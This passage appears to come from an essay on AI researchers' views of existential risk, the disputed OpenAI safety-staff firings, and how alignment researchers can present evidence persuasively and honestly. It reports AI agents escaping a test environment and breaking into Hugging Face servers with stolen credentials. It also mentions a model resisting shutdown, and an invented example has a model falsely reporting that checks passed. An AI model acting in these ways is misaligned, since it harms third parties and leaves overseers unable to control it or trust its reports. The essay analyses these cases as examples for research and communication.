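If unfamiliarity caused the scepticism, reading the arguments should reduce it. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

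Field took the lack of change as a sign of settled worldviews, and wrote that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs. The result is too weak to support either claim. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Joy's text is mostly about other technologies. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which gives people who have thought about a subject for years little reason to change their minds. The Harvard audience heard the case for an hour, and those who already knew the arguments well still changed their estimates very little.

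### Asking for odds or for the biggest worry

The best-known figure on what AI researchers believe comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. One question was nearly the same as the one Kestin and Soares later asked at Harvard. Half of the 1,321 researchers who answered it put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5% or less, but the average was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures (Kestin and Soares give both numbers).

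O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking AI researchers for predictions treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the wording of a question can substantially change the answer, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Answers can also change quickly. In 2022 the median researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. A year later, that date had moved to 2047.

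O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in a survey that 4,260 researchers completed in summer 2024. The survey's response rate was also low, at 7.6%. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk.

Researchers outside that 3% may still take the danger seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, for example, may worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The figure also depends on how the survey team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). With these included, up to 12% named something close to what alignment researchers worry about, which is about as many as named malicious use. Asking an open question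 brings out a wider range of worries than asking for odds, but it doesn't measure how likely people think each one is.

Other surveys find that AI researchers see more benefits than the public does, but also recognise the risks. Bao and colleagues, whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

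All these surveys were done before July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon speed up its own development until people can no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. People chose whether to sign, so the statement doesn't show what a typical researcher thinks. But the signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, so such warnings no longer come only from outsiders.

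### The objections

Some researchers may reject the warnings through motivated reasoning, because accepting them would threaten their income or their self-image as people who do good. Others may privately share the concern but keep quiet for fear of sounding like science fiction. But many who reject the warnings have reasons that deserve an answer, whatever their motives.

One common objection is that current methods will not produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's participants thought they could, and in a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to do so. People who warn about AI can reply that the danger does not depend on which method produces AGI first. The objection is about when AGI will arrive, and it has become harder to defend since *Pacing the Frontier* reported that leading companies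 believe they could be close to automating AI research. Those companies might be wrong, and they have reasons to sound optimistic.

A related objection is that forecasts of rapid progress simply extend a line on a graph. One of Field's participants noted that if the trend in computer chips continued for ever, transistors would eventually be smaller than physics allows. Every exponential trend stops eventually, but we can't infer from this whether AI will level off below human ability or far above it.

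Other researchers deny that AI systems have goals at all. They argue that a language model has no wish to survive, so people who fear a machine rebellion misunderstand what it is. The argument from instrumental convergence requires only that a system be good at finding steps towards whatever task it has, not that it wish to survive. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Those who deny that AI has goals can point out that the agents were only doing a task, as tools do, while those who accept the argument can point out that the agents took a harmful step nobody had asked for. The incident is not evidence that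 the agents would resist being switched off.

Some critics think the argument that AI could cause extinction rests on stories instead of evidence. Field relates this to the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineers, who start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse, and philosophers, who reason about very advanced systems that nobody has built. A researcher who trusts only the first approach will find most writing on extinction unconvincing, and could apply the same standard to any other subject.

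Many researchers worry more about what people and companies will do with AI, such as building autonomous weapons or increasing inequality, than about AI causing human extinction. This is a disagreement about priorities, and a researcher can hold this view while accepting that extinction is possible.

### How to tell self-interest from disagreement

Surveys give mixed evidence that self-interest shapes AI researchers' views. If it did, we would expect company researchers to be less worried than academics. O'Donovan and colleagues did find company researchers more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, though this may be partly because worried people avoid jobs at AI companies. But company researchers were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and neither answer obviously serves an employer's interests. In Field's survey,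 industry researchers disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

One answer in Field's survey does look like solution aversion. When asked what was least plausible in the text they had read, one participant complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it. The participant was objecting to regulation, not to the argument that AI is dangerous. We can't tell from one answer how common this is, and the participant may have had other doubts.

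Neither survey varied researchers' motives for rejecting a warning, so neither could test whether they reject warnings defensively. A better test would give machine learning researchers the same report of an experiment in which a model evaded its supervisors. Half would read that a minor patch could fix the problem, and half that companies would have to stop the kind of training these researchers work on. If the second group found more faults in the experiment, self-interest would be a likely reason.

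Researchers could also write down in advance what would change their minds. Someone who says AGI is too far away to matter should worry more as it gets closer. If they raise a new objection each time an old one fails, they are more likely to be reacting defensively, although some people have several good reasons from the start.

### People who warn have interests too

Safety researchers also have jobs, funding and friendships that depend on a particular answer. If the danger turned out to be small, many would have spent years on a problem that didn't need solving. A safety researcher who privately came to think the risk was exaggerated might find that as awkward to admit as an engineer would find it to admit being worried. Safety researchers were the group in Field's survey that most firmly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. This doesn't show bias, since people presumably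 enter the field because they are worried, just as people who are not worried may go into other parts of AI.

The test with the cheap and expensive fixes would also work on safety researchers, except that their motive would be to doubt reassurance rather than warnings. They could all read the same reassuring result, with half told that it would end funding for their line of work and the other half told that their funding was secure.

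The researchers who study this disagreement are not neutral either. Field did the survey on a fellowship that also supports AI safety researchers, and concluded that sceptics need to learn more about AI safety. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study technology and society, concluded that researchers and policymakers should spend less time speculating about the future and more on social harms. They also point out that scientists have often wrongly blamed public mistrust on ignorance. Field's explanation of expert scepticism might be a similar mistake. This is a reason to check how both teams interpreted their numbers, though it doesn't affect the numbers themselves.

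According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), *Pacing the Frontier* also led some academics and AI practitioners to suspect that leading companies wanted to use regulation to change the rules after losing ground. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that preaching doom and centralising control was itself more dangerous. But Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a company's interests evidently don't determine what everyone who works there will say.

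### The dismissals at OpenAI

What researchers say in public also depends on the personal consequences they expect. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

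OpenAI said that the three employees it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not disclose the details or link the firings to METR.

The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning and spot trouble. The three wrote that senior staff knew about this work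 and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Korbak and Balesni don't deny sharing information with outsiders, but say they followed the rules in force at the time, when OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation. The company could sincerely believe that they broke its rules even if they sincerely believe that they didn't. Both sides have reputations to protect, and outsiders cannot see the evidence.

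Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three firings, employees who can't tell what they are allowed to say may stop talking to outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this. But they also noted that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which the company endorsed. Signing a statement that one's employer supports is much safer than telling an outside evaluator about a problem the employer would prefer to keep private.

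Outsiders cannot tell whether employees who voice no concerns have none or are hiding them. A list experiment, like the one that found hidden climate sceptics, could estimate how many employees are hiding concerns.

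## How alignment researchers can present evidence

Most tests of how to present evidence come from health campaigns, advertising and climate communication, and very few concern AI. They suggest that wording matters less than communicators hope. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 choices persuaders can make, such as whether to tell a story or how fast to speak, using 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The better option typically had an advantage of about *r* = 0.10 (roughly *d* = 0.2).

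For 28 of the 30 choices O'Keefe and Hoeken studied, the option that works better on average could easily do worse in the next similar study. They calculated a prediction interval for each choice, which is the range in which the next study's result will probably fall. (A confidence interval describes only the average.) In those 28 cases, the range included both positive and negative values. The two exceptions were giving more evidence and a sales trick that confuses people with an odd phrase before the pitch.

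These figures suggest that researchers lose little persuasiveness by choosing the more honest of two presentations. They don't show that persuasion is hopeless, because they compare one message with another.

### Evidence that others can check

When a company reports that its own model behaved dangerously, most readers have to take its word for it. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing their test instructions, code and full transcripts, and by asking an unconnected team to repeat the experiment. People who distrust the company can then examine the published material or rely on the other team's results.

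The closest research is a set of 31 studies that compared messages with more evidence to messages with less. The average advantage of including more evidence was 0.225, with a prediction interval from 0.04 to 0.40. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports smaller gains from naming the sources of one's information (0.07) and from spelling out the steps of an argument (0.14). All these studies predate modern AI, and none tested the effect of letting people check the evidence.

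According to *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), people who give many arguments seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. Researchers may avoid the second impression by summarizing two strong experiments and linking to the rest.

Few readers will rerun an experiment, so most of the benefit of publishing its details depends on someone else rerunning it and reporting what they found. Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as instructions for getting a model to help build a weapon. Researchers can show these to an outside evaluator in confidence, provided the evaluator is free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

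### Observed behaviour before forecasts

To believe a forecast that AI will escape human control, people have to accept a long chain of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. They have to accept much less to believe a report of what a model did last month.

The research company Engagious tested two kinds of evidence for AI risk in focus groups of American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the company replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were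 horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

This is one of the few tests of these practices on AI, but it was not an experiment. Different people attended the two rounds, the company also changed other parts of the script, and the published summary gives no figures.

People can also conclude more from a real incident than it supports. The break-in was far less severe than extinction, and some of the August participants may have used films to imagine how AI could get from one to the other. They brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although the script itself had mentioned Hollywood. Researchers can reduce this risk by describing the incident first, then separately explaining what they think it implies and why.

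### Numbers for uncertainty

Scientists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows how much each addition changed trust, as an effect size (*d*).

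| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely reduced trust in its source. Saying vaguely that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust more, perhaps reasonably, because that wording could hide a large error. Adding only the word "estimated" did not affect trust, but it also did not make clear that the figure was uncertain.

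The researchers then ran a trial on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who saw unemployment reported as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The result also held for a contested subject. People's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to a range around migration figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants.

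Readers may not be able to tell whether the range around an estimate is wide. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range, people thought the figure was about equally uncertain. It may therefore help to explain what the range means in practice, for example that the true rate could be twice the estimate.

All these experiments concerned facts about the past or present. An alignment researcher can calculate a range for how often a model misbehaved in a test, but a range for the chance of extinction comes from judgement, not from a sample. Readers might react differently to "between 5% and 50%" when nobody can say how the researcher arrived at it.

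### Answering the strongest objection

A two-sided message mentions arguments against its own position, while a one-sided message leaves them out. In a meta-analysis by O'Keefe, two-sided messages were on average more persuasive than one-sided ones in the 42 studies where they refuted the objections (0.08), but less persuasive in the 65 where they mentioned the objections without answering them (−0.05). O'Keefe and Hoeken later reported no average difference across all 107 studies (−0.002), because the two results nearly cancel out.

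Two-sided messages may be especially useful with firm opponents. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) found in three studies with 963 people that such messages could make people with strong attitudes more open to the opposite position.

Researchers who warn about an AI risk should answer the objection that informed critics raise. For example, if a model resisted being switched off in an experiment, critics might say that its instructions practically told it to resist. The researchers could answer by repeating the test without those instructions. Refuting the claim that computers are just calculators would be easier, but it would not impress anyone who knows the subject.

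Sometimes researchers have no good answer to a serious objection. The meta-analysis suggests that admitting this will make their message slightly less persuasive, but they should still do it, because readers who don't know about the objection can't judge the evidence properly. None of these sources tested two-sided messages about AI.

### Interests, predictions and past mistakes

People who later learn that a researcher owned shares in an AI company may conclude that the researcher was hiding them. Disclosing such interests in advance prevents this, but it probably also makes people trust the researcher's claims less. When Barnes and colleagues told students about a scientist's financial conflict of interest, the students held it against the claim. But the experiment did not compare an interest that the scientist had volunteered with one that somebody else had exposed, so it doesn't show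 whether a researcher is better off disclosing. The WHO's experience in 2009 suggests that secrecy can damage trust too.

Readers need to know a researcher's interests to decide how much weight to give their testimony, so there is a case for disclosure whether or not it makes the testimony more persuasive. This includes interests that favor raising an alarm, such as a grant the researcher would lose if the danger turned out to be small.

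People may suspect that researchers would give a warning whatever they found, and disclosure doesn't show otherwise. To address this suspicion, researchers can state before an experiment which result would make them less concerned, then publish that result if it occurs. In the model of a biased source, one reassuring report is enough to rule out a source that always gives warnings. The promise alone proves little, because anyone can name a result that will never happen, so it is better to choose one that a sceptic would expect to see.

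Researchers can also keep a public list of their earlier warnings, with the date of each, the probability they gave and what happened. OpenAI's list, for instance, would include its decision to withhold GPT-2. The closest evidence comes from Eiser and White's work on nuclear plants, in which admitting a missed danger limited the loss of trust, but this may not apply to admitting that a danger was exaggerated.

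Such a list has to include every warning, because researchers who choose which mistakes to admit can pick harmless ones. Some entries will stay ambiguous because precautions may have prevented the predicted harm.

We don't yet know whether any of these three habits makes people more willing to believe a warning about AI. Researchers could easily test this by adding each habit to the same report for a random half of its readers.

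### A specific response

A frightened person who sees nothing useful to do may stop listening, so a warning should name an action that would reduce the danger. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, messages were more persuasive on average when they depicted the recommended action as effective (an effect size of 0.198) and when their recommendations were specific rather than general (0.101). Both prediction intervals included negative values, so either choice could make a particular message less persuasive.

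The Engagious groups give some support for this in the case of AI. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems or an emergency off switch, than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. In the July groups, people supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

People may dismiss a finding because they dislike the measure proposed with it (solution aversion), so it helps to report the finding separately and to mention more than one possible response. Researchers also shouldn't make people feel able to act by exaggerating how well a measure would work. If nobody knows how to control a much more capable system, researchers can say so and recommend something that would still help, such as requiring companies to report incidents.

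### A worked example

The following result is invented. Researchers gave an AI model 400 programming tasks and asked it to report whether its software had passed a set of checks. In 12 of the 400 runs, the model misreported its own work. An alarming summary might read:

A leading AI model repeatedly deceived its makers during testing by claiming to have finished work that it had not. AI systems are already learning to hide the truth from humans, and experts fear that time to stop them is running out.

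A better summary, with the other details also invented, might read:

> In 12 of 400 test runs (3%; 95% confidence interval 2% to 5%), an AI model reported that its software had passed checks that the software had failed or that the model had never run. We chose tasks that the model could not finish in the time allowed, because we expected these to produce false reports. In 400 runs with similar tasks that it could finish, it made two false reports (0.5%). We tested one model on one kind of task, so we do not know how often it misreports its work in ordinary use. We also cannot tell whether it did so to hide a failure or because it lost track of what it had done. We recommend that companies rerun the checks automatically instead of relying on the model's report. Doing this exposed all 12 false reports. We will repeat the difficult tasks after the model's next update. If it makes no more than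 two false reports in 400 runs, we will say publicly that we are less concerned. Our code and transcripts are public. Two of us own shares in the company that makes the model, and the third has a grant for AI safety research.

The alarming summary starts with a real finding but adds claims the experiment cannot support. "Lying" and "deceived" imply an intention that nobody measured. "Repeatedly" is true of 12 runs but leaves out the other 388, and the last sentence bases a forecast about humanity on a test of programming reports. The summary also omits that the researchers chose tasks likely to produce false reports.

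The better summary isn't meant to reassure readers. If a company ran a million tasks as difficult as these, a 3% rate would mean about 30,000 false reports. At the rate for the easier tasks, there would be about 5,000, so readers can't apply the 3% to everything the model does.

The promised retest is also fair. If the true rate were still 3%, the model would make two or fewer false reports in 400 runs in only about one in 2,000 retests. But passing would not show that the problem had gone, because even 400 runs with no false reports would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%.

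An editor will probably cut the longer text, so the researchers should write their own headline, such as "AI model misreported its work in 3% of difficult tests". The alarming version might still spread further, as the gloomy climate message did in the 63-country study. An experiment comparing the two summaries would need to measure what readers understood as well as how worried they were, because a summary could worry readers but leave them wrongly thinking that the model lied in most of its tests.

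### Preparing people to listen

Psychologists have also tried to make people less defensive before they read a warning. In self-affirmation, people think or write about something they value, such as their family or sense of humour. In theory, people who feel secure about themselves have less need to reject a message that implies they have behaved foolishly.

*The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), a meta-analysis of 144 tests, found that self-affirmation had small benefits for accepting a health message (*d* = 0.17), intending to change behaviour (0.14) and changing it (0.32). Surprisingly, the effect was largest for behaviour, which is usually the hardest to influence. That result may be inflated, because the 46 tests of behaviour averaged only 59 participants and small studies often overstate effects.

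Larger studies are not always so encouraging. *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention?* reports one of the largest experiments on self-affirmation and health behaviour, which found no evidence of a benefit among female sex workers in Senegal. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* suggests that self-affirmation can even make a message less persuasive. The proposed explanation is that people who feel secure judge a message more dispassionately, which helps a good message but not one that seems unreasonable.

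Self-affirmation, in which people write about their values before reading a warning, seems a poor fit for most warnings about AI. Newspaper readers won't have done the exercise first, and the warnings seldom imply that members of the public are doing anything wrong. They do imply this about AI researchers, so a workshop for researchers might be a better place to try it.

Another method, inoculation, warns people in advance about misleading arguments and shows them weakened examples, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. In six experiments and a field study on YouTube, people who had seen the videos were better at recognising the techniques. *A signal detection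 theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable content from misleading content.

Other tests have been disappointing. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, gave 6,816 people either one of six short protective texts or no such text, then showed them 20 real posts containing climate disinformation. The posts weakened people's belief in climate change, and the texts did almost nothing to prevent it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that people who recognise a technique when a researcher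 asks about it may not notice it while scrolling.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims and told them that persuasive language does not make a claim false. Among 749 American adults, this training did not significantly improve the overall ability to tell true claims from false ones. It did improve that ability for unfamiliar claims, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), and it did not make people more doubtful of true claims. This is mildly encouraging because warnings about AI are unfamiliar to many people, although the study was not about AI risk.

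Opponents of a warning can use inoculation too. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, asked 521 people in the United Kingdom to rate how manipulative climate headlines were, from 1 to 7. Without preparation, people gave "doom" headlines an average of 4.40 and ordinary ones 3.31. After a video about emotional manipulation, the average ratings were 5.34 and 3.33. People who found the doom headlines more manipulative also had weaker intentions to help the environment, but they may have cared less about the climate to begin with.

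The same video would probably make people suspicious of "AI caught lying to its makers" but not of "AI model misreported its work in 3% of difficult tests". A researcher who uses inoculation should aim it at a specific bad argument, such as the claim that a warning must be false because the speaker would profit from it. Telling people in advance to distrust everyone who doubts the danger would also protect the researcher's mistakes from criticism.

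### Present harms or extinction?

People who worry that AI could cause extinction disagree about whether to lead with that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues favour starting with harms that people already notice. In their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. AI itself ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

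The August script that Engagious used also began with present problems, but then covered the Hugging Face break-in and, after that, catastrophe. This supports starting with familiar harms, but it doesn't support leaving out extinction.

People who prefer to lead with extinction can reply that a campaign about jobs may result only in retraining schemes. They can also point out that Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms.

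A message that tests well can still deceive people, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a researcher thinks AI will probably kill everyone but talks only about jobs, because a message test found that voters would rather hear about them. Voters will naturally assume that jobs are what worries the researcher most. If they later discover the real reason for the campaign, they will have good grounds to distrust the next one. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely but leads with it because it attracts reporters also misleads people about what worries them most.

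Speakers have to choose what to say first, and a researcher who sincerely worries about both unemployment and extinction can honestly open with unemployment. This becomes misleading when the researcher relies on the audience having a false idea of what they believe. They can avoid this by stating their main worry, and how likely they think it is, in the same talk or article.

This kind of candour may lose some support, though the small effects in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review suggest the loss will usually be small. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes four experiments with 4,607 people that point in a similar direction. However, the experiments compared true information with false information, and did not compare speakers who reveal their priorities with those who conceal them.

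### Telling critics that they are in denial

Attributing an objection to motivated reasoning does not refute it, because a person's motive for raising an objection has no bearing on whether it is correct. An engineer who dreads losing their job can still be right that an experiment had no control group.

The accusation is also nearly impossible to support, because even a good experiment can detect defences only in groups, not in individuals. If the critic rejects the accusation, the accuser can treat that as further denial, so nothing the critic says could count against it. Critics can make the same kind of accusation by saying that safety researchers need a catastrophe to give their lives meaning.

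Such accusations probably reduce trust, though none of the sources described here tested this directly. Fewer than half of the people in the 68-country survey thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views, and a researcher who responds to an objection by diagnosing the person who raised it is unlikely to change that. Onlookers who share the objection will also notice that it hasn't been answered.

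Researchers will learn more by asking critics which step of the argument they reject and what evidence would change their minds than by speculating about their motives. Some critics will have no answer, but that doesn't prove they are being defensive. Others will point out a problem, such as a missing control group, that the researchers can then fix with another experiment.
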